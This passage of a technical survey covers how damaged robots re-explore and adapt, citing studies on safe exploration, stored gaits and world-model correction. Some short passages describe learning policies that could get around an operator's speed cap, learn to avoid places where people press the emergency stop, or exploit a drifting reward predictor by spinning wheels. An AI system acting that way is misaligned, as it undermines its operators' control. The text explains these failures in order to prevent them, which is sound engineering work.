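(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455

so the agent never tries again, even if the action starts to pay at step 101. Given its beliefs, the agent has made no mistake. The result does depend on those beliefs, in which a late improvement becomes less and less likely. The robot that tested its second gait every 141 steps believed that improvements arrived at a steady rate, and it never had a reason to stop.

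Theorists have therefore looked for agents that are guaranteed to learn. Let V* be the most reward an agent could expect from its present position, and V the reward it can expect from its own policy, both scaled so that 1 means the maximum reward for ever. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V* − V shrinks to zero in every computable world, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" still counts as optimal, because V* is measured from its present position and nothing better is possible from there.

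Cohen and colleagues proved that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated, assuming that no course of action in the true world leads to almost perfect rewards for ever. They call this assumption No Heaven. An agent is incapacitated if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, as when a robot is wedged so firmly that nothing it does can damage it.

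The proof supposes that the agent tries some plan, such as walking off a ledge, a few times and then never again. There could be a second world that has been identical so far, but in which the next attempt would bring perfect rewards for ever. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it never makes that attempt in the second world either. It is then not optimal in that world, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every plan in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and that chance falls toward zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average.

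The Dyna-Q+ clock creates a similar danger on a practical timescale. Suppose engineers have written into the robot's dynamics model that stepping off a ledge loses 100 points. With κ = 0.034, as in the example of the two gaits, the bonus for a neglected action passes 100 after about 8.7 million steps, or 48 hours at fifty steps a second. The agent then starts planning to walk to the ledge and step off.

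Cohen and colleagues offer an alternative agent, called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over. Because there is a finite amount to learn, handovers become rare, and in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. They tested a simplified version in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a 20% chance of hiding a permanent trap. The mentor was given the trap locations and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents and its mentor, and it handed over in about 7% of steps.

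The guarantee covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on a wrong belief when it isn't exploring. The method also needs a mentor who avoids the traps, and on Mars nobody knew where the soft sand was. Still, a human driver has one advantage over a supervisor who vetoes bad moves. A driver who sticks to familiar manoeuvres may avoid a danger without recognising it, whereas the supervisor has to recognise it in time.

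It is unclear how far the theorem applies to ordinary robots. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the result, one commenter objects that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they need not try everything. Cohen replies that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Another commenter asks why designers shouldn't use a Bayesian agent. Cohen answers that such an agent's caution depends entirely on its initial beliefs, so it may still settle on the wrong balance between learning and staying safe.

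The commenters are largely right about robots. The theorem concerns agents guaranteed to succeed in every computable world, given unlimited time, and a robot with a five-year service life and a simulator with sensible physics doesn't need that guarantee. But the theorem still implies that a rule telling the robot to keep retrying every action must have exceptions. Engineers have to exclude the ledge from the exploration bonus, because a bonus that keeps growing will eventually outweigh any finite penalty.

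### Learning under a safety penalty

Finite penalties are nevertheless the usual way to teach a learning agent caution. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) measured how well they work when the robot's body keeps changing. One test used a half-cheetah, a simulated runner with one front and one back leg. The simulator removed or restored a leg every million steps, for eight stretches in all. The runner earned reward for running forward, and each step above 3.2 metres per second counted as one safety violation. A four-legged "ant" followed the same schedule but lost two legs at a time. In a third test, a robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping a coffee mug in the way, and the violation was measured as the mug's tilt in degrees.

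The study compared eight algorithms, with five training runs for each. Its own method, Safe EWC, builds on PPO, as Reactive Exploration does. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward and uses elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to network weights that mattered under earlier conditions. CPO and CPPO-PID are existing algorithms designed to keep the expected cost under a limit.

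| Method | Half-cheetah reward | Half-cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety term | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 0.89 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 0.85 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 577 | 2,689 | 801 | 0.01 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 0.14 | 25,014 |

On the half-cheetah, Safe EWC cut the cost by about 95% and the reward by about a fifth. That looks like a good trade-off, but the method's cost varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 452) that its lead over CPO there is uncertain. A low cost can also result from running badly, because the safety rule is a speed limit. An agent that trained on stored experience had a fairly low cost of 667, mainly because it hardly learned to run.

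Safe EWC succeeded only 14% of the time on the arm tasks, probably because of the penalty. A mug lying on its side is tilted 90 degrees, which takes 450 points off the reward at every step until the mug is upright again or the 500-step trial ends. The arm can avoid this loss by staying well away from the mug, but the mug stands between the arm and its task. Coursey and colleagues also attribute the drop to the altered reward. Where the penalty is applied matters too. When they moved it from the reward into the network's training loss, the half-cheetah's cost was 6,423, the same as with no safety term.

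The timing of the violations is a bigger problem for re-exploration, because the agent is most likely to break a safety rule just after a change, when it is trying new things and its old behavior no longer works. CPO's safety cost jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, though the rule about the mug had not changed, and jumped again when the button task returned. Safe EWC showed no such jump in that test, but it also completed few of the tasks.

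The study was easier than real service in two ways. The agent was told when each change happened, but a robot in the field would have to rely on its detector. The safety limits were also soft, so the agent could break them and only lose points. Coursey and colleagues leave hard limits, which the agent must never break, as an open problem.

### Limits outside the learned software

Engineers can impose many hard limits without solving that problem, because the learned network doesn't have to enforce them. A small separate program between the policy and the motors passes on each command the policy requests, reduces it or stops the robot. Training changes the policy's weights but can't alter this program. Spirit's tilt limit worked this way, and it stopped the drive even though the engineers had planned the movement themselves.

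Speed limits protect well against collisions but do little against falls. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a 15.7 kg Go2 carries about 18 joules walking at 1.5 metres per second and less than one at 0.3 metres per second. If the same robot's body drops 30 cm, it releases about 46 joules however slowly it was walking. Crouching before a trial, so that the body can drop only 10 cm, cuts that to about 15. Force limits keep a robot from pushing hard against a loose slab, but a legged robot needs force to stand, so too tight a limit will make it fall.

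A limit that suits a healthy machine can be fatal to a damaged one. A cap on spinning speed is sensible for an ordinary drone, yet a drone that has lost a rotor has to spin to stay up. The limiter therefore needs a separate set of limits for each fallback, prepared in advance. Zhou and colleagues do this for sideways acceleration. After a failure their planner assumes that only two rotors are available. If F is the greatest thrust those two can produce, m the mass and g gravity, then without air drag the limit is at most

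√(F² − (mg)²) / m

If a drone's four rotors can lift four times its weight, then on two rotors F is twice the weight and the limit is 1.7 g, compared with 3.9 g on all four. If the four rotors can lift only twice the weight, then on two rotors F equals the weight and the limit is zero. That drone can at best hover, so it should land.

Where a robot experiments matters as much as the size of the trial. Many learning algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. This is nearly true on a flat, empty floor but false on a ledge. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child, whose parents try to keep its surroundings safe enough for mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." A robot that still has a working fallback can use it to reach a flat, empty floor before trying anything new. A common rule for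 trials is to take only actions after which the robot can probably return to where it was.

Trials can also start small. Before Spirit's revived wheel took part in another drive, the team planned to run low-voltage electrical tests and then turn that wheel briefly by itself after each step. An electrical test moves nothing, and turning one wheel risks a single part, while a full drive risks the whole rover. A damaged walking robot could likewise measure a motor's resistance, then move the joint while lying down, then stand, and only then take a step.

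The protections can also cause false alarms in the robot's fault detector. Suppose the Sentry crew's speed cap of 0.6 metres per second applied to a vehicle that learns. If the policy commands 1.0 and the vehicle moves at 0.6, the dynamics model's residual is large, and the detector cannot distinguish the cap from a thruster that has lost 40% of its strength. If the alarm then starts re-learning, the robot may learn to get around its operator's speed cap.

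Whether a policy can get around an operator's speed limit depends on the form of the limit. A clamp cuts every request above 0.6 down to 0.6, so larger requests have no effect. Some operators instead scale every command down, say by half, and a policy that learns to double its requests soon returns to full speed. Zhang and colleagues imitated weak joints with this kind of scaling, so a policy trained to compensate for those joints would also compensate for the operator's limit.

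The remedy is to record both the command the policy requested and the command the limiter sent to the motors, and to give the dynamics model only the second. The model then predicts 0.6 metres per second, the vehicle moves at 0.6, and the detector raises no alarm. The detector also needs a message whenever an operator sets or lifts a limit or takes over the controls, so that it does not treat the change as damage. The policy should receive the current limit as an input so that it can plan a slower route instead of repeatedly requesting speeds above the limit.

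A robot that loses reward each time somebody presses its emergency stop button may learn to avoid the places where people press it. Leaving the stopped periods out of the training data removes most of that incentive, though a robot rewarded for distance covered still earns less on a day with many stops.

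## Choosing which actions to try

Limits on tilt, force and speed reduce the harm from each trial, but the total risk also depends on the number of trials. If each trial has a 0.1% chance of destroying the robot, eight trials carry a total risk of 0.8% and a thousand carry 63%. Robots that recovered from damage by plain trial and error used to need hundreds of thousands of movements, according to Scientific American. The magazine quotes the computer scientist Josh Bongard as saying that a planetary rover that tried so many "may damage itself further or fall off a cliff."

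*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) introduced Intelligent Trial and Error, a method that typically needs about eight trials. Much of the later work on quick recovery builds on this method or is compared with it.

Their test robot has six legs and 18 motors, and 36 settings control the size and timing of its leg movements. Each setting can take 21 values, which allows more than 10⁴⁷ gaits. In simulations of the robot missing a leg, the better of two standard methods that searched these settings directly reached only 0.08 metres per second after 150 trials, while their own method reached 0.26 metres per second after 17 trials.

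### A store of varied gaits

Most of the work happens before deployment, in a simulator of the undamaged robot. The software labels each gait by the fraction of time each of the six feet is on the ground. It rounds each fraction to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible labels, and keeps only the fastest gait found so far for each label.

The search starts from 400 random gaits. The software then picks a stored gait at random, changes a few of its settings, simulates the result and works out its label. It stores the new gait if no gait has that label yet, or if the new gait is faster than the stored gait with that label. After 40 million rounds, which took a 16-core computer two weeks, the store held about 13,000 gaits.

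Because the store keeps the fastest gait for each label, not just the fastest overall, it includes gaits that hardly use the left middle leg, for example, and others that hardly use the right front one. The method assumes that a gait which barely uses a leg will work about as well after that leg breaks, so nobody has to simulate a missing leg.

### Learning from each trial

After the damage, the predicted speeds are wrong for many gaits but not for all. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait an estimated speed and an uncertainty, works out which predictions to lower. After the first trial, the correction for any gait x is

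new estimate of x = old estimate of x + s × (measured speed − predicted speed)

where s is the similarity between x and the gait that the robot has just tried. It is 1 for the same gait and falls towards 0 as the labels become more different. By the team's formula, two gaits whose labels differ by one step for one leg have a similarity of about 0.75. If one gait keeps a foot down three-quarters of the time and the other never uses that foot, the similarity is about 0.17. With several trials, the software combines all the corrections so that it does not count overlapping evidence twice.

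The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of

estimate + 0.05 × uncertainty

The uncertainty starts at 1 for every gait and shrinks for gaits similar to those already tried. Cully and colleagues gave it little weight because they had already done most of the exploring in simulation. The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the highest speed estimated for any stored gait, or after 20 trials.

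A robot has four stored gaits. It tries gait A first because A has the highest predicted speed, but it measures a speed of only 0.10 metres per second.

| Gait | Predicted speed | Similarity to A | Estimate after trying A | Estimate + 0.05 × uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.26 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

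A fell 0.22 short of its estimate, so B's estimate drops by 0.9 × 0.22, or about 0.20, while C and D lose only 0.02 each. The robot skips B and tries C, and measures 0.23. No estimate is now higher than 0.23, so the search stops after two trials. Without the similarity rule, the robot would have tried B next and probably wasted the trial, since A and B are likely to depend on the same damaged leg.

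### Results on real robots

Cully and colleagues ran 240 experiments on the six-legged robot, 40 for each condition below. The standard gait is hand-designed and always keeps three feet on the ground.

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
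| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With one or two damaged legs, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds. Each trial took about eight seconds, including five of walking. The typical run fits the paper's headline figure of "less than two minutes", but the slowest 5% took more than 134 seconds. Only two of the 240 experiments reached the limit of 20 trials.

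The team also broke an eight-jointed arm in 14 ways and had it reach over a bin to drop a ball. The arm succeeded in every run for 12 of the faults, usually in fewer than 11 trials. For the other two, it succeeded in 60% and 80% of runs, because the store had no arm positions that would have worked.

The store of gaits contributes more than the sophisticated search does. In simulations of lost legs, trying stored gaits at random gave 0.21 metres per second after 17 trials, compared with 0.26 for the full method. A team with little time could therefore build the store first and use a very simple search.

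### Trials without a reset

The walking tests treated each trial as a fresh start on an open floor. A robot in a corridor has to begin each trial where the last one ended, and if it is facing a wall, it learns little from trying its fastest forward gait. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) addressed this by having the robot run its trials as it travels.

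Their store holds about 1,500 actions for a six-legged robot, each lasting three seconds and labelled with the position where the intact robot would end up. After the damage, a Gaussian process corrects these predicted positions. Before every action, a planner simulates many sequences of actions, drawing the outcomes from the corrected but still uncertain predictions. Reaching the target scores 100 points and hitting an obstacle loses 1,000. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence, corrects its predictions and plans again.

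The team removed a real robot's right middle leg and sent the robot to a series of targets 2.8 metres apart. The robot needed a median of 13 actions per target, compared with 28 when the same planner used the uncorrected store. With an obstacle in the middle of the arena, the medians were 18 and 25. In simulation, a rival method that learned without a store never reached a target, even with 100 actions for each.

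Thirteen actions took only 39 seconds to carry out, but the planner needed up to 50 seconds to choose each one, so reaching a target could take over ten minutes. An outside camera system tracked the robot's position and the software had a complete map of the obstacles, neither of which a robot in rubble would have. The calculations also slow down sharply as data accumulate, which limited the method to a few hundred actions.

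A trial that lasts a few seconds can also mislead. In *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, Kim (2026) ran each candidate gait for 12 seconds on simulated damaged robots and trained a model to predict how well it would keep working. After new damage, the robot tries a gait for 0.75 seconds, or 1.5 seconds if it looks workable, then walks for 0.75 seconds in the best gait so far. It runs at most ten trials, with no reset between them.

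Kim's rule for choosing the next trial subtracts some of the uncertainty from each prediction, whereas Cully's adds some. Kim's rule subtracts half the uncertainty on the first trial and about a third afterwards. Suppose one gait has a predicted quality of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.20, and another has 0.26 with an uncertainty of 0.04. On the first trial, Kim's rule scores them 0.20 and 0.24, so the robot tries the second gait, while Cully's rule would pick the first.

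Over 108 tasks with cut, broken or locked legs, the final gaits from Kim's method scored 0.106 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those from a baseline modelled on Intelligent Trial and Error. Kim's method also had a rate of very poor final gaits 28 percentage points lower. It beat the robot's unchanged default gait by only 0.086, so the baseline must have ended slightly worse than the default gait. The baseline also ended with a very poor gait in about ten more tasks per hundred than the default did.

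This result is a reason to be wary of short trials, but it doesn't refute Cully and colleagues. Kim's baseline had 24 gaits to choose from, compared with 13,000 in Cully's study, and its trials lasted at most 1.5 seconds instead of five. Unlike the baseline, Kim's model also received a description of the damage, including which leg was affected. A simple safeguard is to have the robot walk in the chosen gait for longer before relying on it, and to compare it with the old gait over the same distance.

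### Without a simulator or a store

The accuracy of the simulator limits how good a store made in simulation can be. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) had a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, build its own store in five hours of walking. A network reduced the robot's posture to two numbers, and the software collected 4,096 ways of moving that differed as much as possible in those numbers, excluding any that left a set of safe postures. People still had to bring the robot back when it strayed out of the training area.

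The team then disabled joints and legs and used Intelligent Trial and Error to search the stored gaits. It beat the comparison methods in three of five kinds of damage on the real robot, though with only two runs of each. In one run with a failed leg, the robot recovered within eight trials. But in simulation, when a whole leg failed, another method with only eight gaits, all close to the best for the healthy robot, did better. Grillotti and colleagues explain that a single network produces all the stored gaits, so even in a large store, some rely on the same legs and fail together.

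*Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) presents a test for robots with no store. Simulated soft-bodied robots with unfamiliar shapes lose some of their actuators and get nine trials. The first three trials change the existing gait by fixed amounts. The other six test the candidates with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a gait would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. The robot can still fall back on its original gait. Each body's score is the worse of its results under two patterns of damage, so one favorable pattern cannot inflate the score.

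### Movements that test a model of the body

The robot can also use its trials to find out what has happened to its body, and then calculate a gait. In 2006 Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson did this with a four-legged robot that had eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. Its software began with a random movement and built 15 candidate models of the body to explain the sensor readings. It then searched for the movement for which the models' predictions differed most, had the robot make that movement, and revised the models. It repeated this until the robot had made 16 movements, then used the most accurate model to design a gait.

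The software for diagnosing faults in a Mars satellite chose its commands on the same principle, but it compared possible faults from a fixed list, whereas this robot built its own models.

When the lower part of one leg came off, the researchers compared this method with 16 random movements, using 30 experiments for each. The robot started from its model of the intact body and had to infer the leg's new length, 9.7 cm. Random movements gave an average error of 4.6 to 5.6 cm, depending on how the software used the data, while movements chosen by this method gave 2.2 cm. The software adjusted only the lengths of known limbs after the damage, so it could not have identified a leg bent sideways. Each experiment also took about 300,000 simulated tests of candidate models, although these put no wear on the robot.

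*Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method for identifying which legs or parts of legs are missing. The method was right in 16 of 18 tests, and both errors came when only one leg was missing. It took about nine and a half minutes on average, nearly nine times as long as a typical gait search, so it is a poor choice when a robot must recover quickly. But a correct model of the body helps with every later task, such as climbing stairs, whereas a gait found by trial helps only with the task it was found for.

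Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *Active Embodiment Identification with Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, trained simulated robots to make informative movements, rewarding them only for how accurately a second network could infer their physical properties from the results. The robots learned to stand still and wiggle their joints. This revealed their total mass to within about 0.25 kg and avoided falls, which ended the run. Their motors' maximum torque and speed were the hardest to infer, because the robots never pushed the motors to their limits. A damaged robot often needs to know those limits, and it can find them only by making larger and riskier movements.

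### Noise, variety and curiosity

Many learning agents have no stored gaits or competing models to choose from, and explore by adding randomness to their actions or by earning extra reward for doing something new. Balloch compared plain PPO with ten such methods. Each agent learned a task, the task changed without notice, and Balloch counted the steps until the agent regained 95% of its best score on the changed task. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, for three of the five changes.

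| Method | A different key opens the door | Lava becomes deadly | Walker's thighs double in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.50 | 2.56 | 3.40 |
| NoisyNets: random noise in the network's weights | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| RE3: reward for visiting varied states | 1.21 | 0.90 | 4.32 |
| DIAYN: learns varied behaviours, chosen at random | 1.52 | 3.65 | 1.66 |
| ICM: reward for surprising results | 1.57 | 7.58 | 4.18 |

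Noise and variety generally helped, but curiosity generally did not. The averages leave out runs that failed to learn either task, so a method that often fails can look faster than it is. Results also varied widely between runs. When the lava became deadly, for example, plain PPO averaged 2.56 million steps with a spread of 2.09 million.

ICM ignores anything the agent's own actions do not affect, and Balloch suggests that this may steer the agent away from a change it did not cause. Balloch's result seems to conflict with that of Steinparz and colleagues, whose curiosity-driven agent used the same kind of filter and adapted when plain PPO could not. Tuning may explain the difference. Steinparz and colleagues set the strength of the curiosity reward separately for each changing task, while Balloch tuned the grid-world agents on a task that never changed.

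NoisyNets did well in the three tests above but failed to find the shortcut when lava became safe. DIAYN, which combines randomness with deliberate variety, found it.

Even the best of these methods learns far too slowly for an emergency. At fifty steps a second, 0.96 million steps would take more than five hours. Agents can use these methods when practising in a simulator or in their own world model, but a robot with a broken leg should try its stored gaits first.

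A curious agent can also get stuck on something unpredictable, such as a flickering screen, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Damage can cause the same problem. If a loose connector makes a joint sensor's readings jump at random, a curious robot may keep moving that joint because it never learns to predict them.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding the agent for learning progress, the amount by which its predictions improve. Suppose the prediction error for the flickering sensor stays at 1.0 however long the robot practises, while the error for a slipping foot falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The robot then earns a progress reward of 0.1 for the foot and 0 for the sensor, whereas a reward for surprise would favour the sensor because its error is larger.

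Choosing movements for which competing models make different predictions also helps keep the robot from repeatedly testing a loose sensor. Once the models have enough data on the sensor, they all predict roughly its average reading, so their predictions are similar even though each is usually wrong.

### Which method to use

These experiments used different robots and tasks, so the table shows only the rough scale of the differences. "Trials" are real movements except in the first two rows.

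| How the robot chooses | Experience needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise (NoisyNets) | 0.6 to 1.7 million steps, in simulation | Movements that nobody has tested, for hours |
| Curiosity (ICM) | 0.8 to 7.6 million steps, in simulation | As above, plus attraction to noise |
| Disagreement between models | 16 movements | Movements chosen because their result is uncertain |
| Stored gaits | About 8 trials of 5 seconds | A gait that was safe before the damage may now flip the robot |
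| Stored actions with planning | 13 to 18 actions of 3 seconds per target | Collisions, if the map of obstacles is wrong |

Stored gaits are the best first choice for a robot with several legs, because it can usually walk in several ways. They help much less on a robot with few ways of moving, such as one with two tracks. If one track jams, the robot can only turn in circles or drag itself along, so it may gain more from two or three movements that test what the jammed track can still do.

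The disagreement method needs a safety limit most because the most informative movement may well be dangerous. Before the search begins, the software should also remove any stored gait that would break the robot's current safety limits. Cully and colleagues' software scores a gait as zero if it tips the robot over, which lets the search continue in the laboratory but is little help to a robot that has overturned in a void.

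### Signs that the search is failing

A search can go wrong without any obvious error, but an operator can spot the problem in the log as repeated trials of nearly identical gaits. One cause is a similarity rule so narrow that a failed trial lowers the estimates for very few other gaits. When Cully and colleagues made the rule much narrower, the search rarely finished within 20 trials. When they instead doubled its width, each trial changed the estimates for 80% of the gaits in the store, and the search finished sooner but sometimes missed good gaits. In the study by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the competing method without a store kept repeating small movements because it had no good prediction for anything else.

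An operator can tell from the prediction errors when a robot is attracted to noise. If it keeps returning to one movement and the error has not fallen after ten or twenty attempts, the robot is probably learning nothing, and the operator should check the sensor.

It is harder to notice that a store contains no suitable gait, because the search can still meet its usual stopping rule. The search stops when a gait's measured speed reaches 90% of the best remaining estimate, and that estimate falls with every failure. In the example with four gaits, if C had measured 0.05 and D 0.04, the best remaining estimate would be A's own 0.10. The search would then stop and report A, even though A reached less than a third of its original predicted speed.

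An absolute minimum would prevent this. If the robot has 30 metres to cover and ten minutes of battery, it needs to move at 0.05 metres per second or faster, so any slower gait counts as a failure regardless of the estimates. If no stored gait reaches the minimum, the robot can search for small changes to its best stored gait, as in *Nine Trials to Recover*, or retrain its policy on the data from the failed trials.

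## Updating the model and the controller

A damaged robot would need many risky trials to relearn walking, turning, climbing and stopping separately. If it has a dynamics model, it can instead correct the model with a little new data and then practise these skills in simulation, without moving.

Suppose the tracked robot's model multiplies each track's command by a strength, originally 1.0 for both tracks, and the right motor then loses half its power. When the software commands 0.4 metres per second on both sides, the model predicts straight motion. But the right track moves at only 0.2 metres per second, and if the tracks are half a metre apart, the robot turns right at 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second. From a few such movements, the robot can infer that the right track's strength is now 0.5. The policy can then practise thousands of drives in the corrected model and learn to double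 the right command or halve the left one.

### Practising inside a learned model

A neural-network model has millions of parameters to correct instead of one. In Dreamer, an encoder compresses the sensor readings into a short list of numbers called the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A reward predictor estimates the score from the latent state, and the policy uses the same state to choose an action.

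Each practice run starts from a moment the robot recorded. The policy picks an action, the transition part predicts what follows, and the reward predictor scores it. This repeats for about 15 steps, and another network estimates the reward after that. Training then makes the better-scoring actions more likely.

After a fault, the software encodes each new reading and adjusts the transition part of the model so that its prediction better matches the encoder's result. Policy training then resumes in the corrected model. Some systems have no policy to retrain, so correcting the model is enough. At every step, they use it to predict the results of many possible actions and carry out the best one.

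### What to keep after a change

Old data can hold the correction back. Dreamer trains on a replay buffer, a store of past experience. Suppose the tracked robot's buffer holds 150,000 steps from before the fault and 10,000 from after it. If the model fits one strength to all of them, the best fit is

(150,000 × 1.0 + 10,000 × 0.5) / 160,000 = 0.97

After 90,000 new steps, the estimate is still 0.81. A network with a memory could in principle learn both conditions and tell them apart, but may not in practice.

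Yang compared three responses in the simulated walker used to test the CUSUM alarm. The agent trained for 150,000 frames and earned a reward of about 900 per episode. Yang then either doubled gravity or halved motor strength. One copy of the agent kept all its data and went on training. Another reset the transition part and the predictors of its dynamics model but kept the encoder and the policy. The last kept all its networks but cut its buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000, so new data soon replaced the old. The table gives the average reward per episode.

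| Change | Frames since the change | Keep everything | Restart the dynamics model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled gravity | 0 to 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Doubled gravity | 30,000 to 90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Halved motor strength | 0 to 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Halved motor strength | 30,000 to 90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

The agent that kept everything never recovered. The agent that discarded old data recovered fastest, and it led the restarted agent over the first 30,000 frames in all three runs of both tests. After that, the gap between them was too small to be meaningful. With weak motors, the difference was 56, 23 and 2 points in the three runs, and Yang calls the result a tie.

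According to Yang, a change in gravity or motor strength alters how the robot moves but not what its sensor readings mean, so the encoder stays correct and only the transition part has to change. It is unclear whether the restarted agent also lost its old data, because Yang describes this in two ways. If it did, the comparison shows only that keeping the learned dynamics speeds up recovery.

Even the best agent regained only about half its original reward. Yang did not train a walker from scratch under the new conditions, so a reward of 460 may be close to the best possible or far below it. The study covers only one task, with three runs per condition from one trained agent. Yang triggered these responses at the known moment of the change, but the agent recovered equally well in the gravity test that used the detector.

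Discarding data can also hurt performance. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept everything returned to about 900, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. That loss of about 184 points is smaller than the 203 or 294 points lost by keeping everything after the severe changes, so on these figures discarding looks slightly safer if a robot can't tell how severe a change is. Yang suggests using the size of the detector's signal to decide how much to discard, but has not tested this. A robot with enough computing power could also train one copy of the model on all its data and another on recent data, then see which predicts the next few movements better.

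Domberg and Schildbach also discard data from before the alarm. They tested a car with socks on its rear wheels, and argue that if they had kept the old data, it might have gone on cornering too fast for longer. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) describes a compromise that removes only the old samples close to new ones. This works well when a passage is blocked, because the robot's data about the rest of the building are still correct. It works less well when a motor weakens, because the robot keeps incorrect data about everywhere it has not yet revisited.

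In an earlier study, *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Schoepp, Taghian and colleagues (2024) found that whether to keep the old network weights and stored data after a fault depends on the learning algorithm. They damaged one rear leg of a simulated four-legged "ant" in four ways, gave a simulated arm two faults, and tested every combination of keeping or discarding the weights and data, with 30 runs each. PPO adapted fastest when it kept its weights, reaching rewards of 3,006 to 4,681 on the ant within 300,000 steps. Keeping its stored data made little difference, because PPO discards them after every update.

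SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from a large buffer but has no dynamics model, generally did best on the ant when it restarted from scratch. It did much worse when it kept its weights but emptied its buffer of 500,000 steps. Yang found the opposite, perhaps because SAC lost its whole buffer at once and had to train on a few unfamiliar experiences, whereas Yang's agent always had about 10,000 steps to learn from.

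The exception in Schoepp and colleagues' results was a frozen position sensor in the arm's shoulder, where PPO did better without its old weights. The arm moved as before, but the old network had learned to rely on a reading that was now false. The same reasoning suggests that a robot should not assume its encoder is still good after a sensor fault.

The study reports adaptation "within minutes", but this is computing time in a fast simulator. PPO needed about 3 million steps to reach its best performance on the ant. At fifty steps a second, a real robot would take nearly 17 hours to complete them.

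### Learning without a reward

All these agents received a reward after the fault, but a robot in rubble often can't measure its reward. Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez (2026), in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots*, used a reward predictor trained before the fault. They first trained Dreamer for 20 million steps in simulations with varied gravity, friction and masses. After the fault, they froze the encoder and the reward predictor and updated only the transition part of the world model, while training the policy in the corrected model.

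They tested this on three simulated machines:

- A rover with 12 motors lost the use of its front right wheel, which could neither turn nor steer.
- A spacecraft lost three of its 12 thrusters.
- A robot arm had to drive a bolt with a screwdriver whose mounting was bent by 15 degrees.

Each robot had 60 minutes to adapt, which gave the rover 90,000 steps, the spacecraft 36,000 and the arm 180,000. The software made 2,048 policy updates for every real step, or about 184 million for the rover.

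Without adaptation, all three failed. An agent that still received true rewards performed nearly as well as one trained from scratch on the damaged machine. The agent without rewards recovered quickly at first but never did as well, and its performance then swung widely and declined, most of all on the spacecraft and the arm.

Orsula and colleagues think the latent state drifted away from the states the reward predictor was trained on. The transition part of Dreamer produces a memory that forms part of the latent state and is also an input to the encoder. Freezing the encoder and the reward predictor therefore does not freeze their inputs.

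Suppose one of those numbers was 0.8 whenever the rover moved at its target speed, and the predictor learned to score 0.8 highly. The first few updates correct the dynamics and barely change what the number means, so the rover improves. After thousands more updates, the target speed may produce 0.5, while 0.8 appears when the wheels spin in place. The frozen predictor still scores 0.8 highly, so the policy may learn to spin the wheels. An agent that receives real rewards avoids this problem because each new reward corrects the predictor.

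Orsula and colleagues did not measure the drift directly. They had already cut the model's learning rate tenfold to protect what it had learned earlier, but the model still got worse. They also say the method needs more computing power than space-grade hardware can supply, so it couldn't yet run on a real rover.

An existing design avoids this kind of drift. Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, compute the latent state from the current readings alone and freeze the whole world model. A small extra network learns a correction to each predicted state:

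corrected prediction = frozen prediction + correction(state, action)

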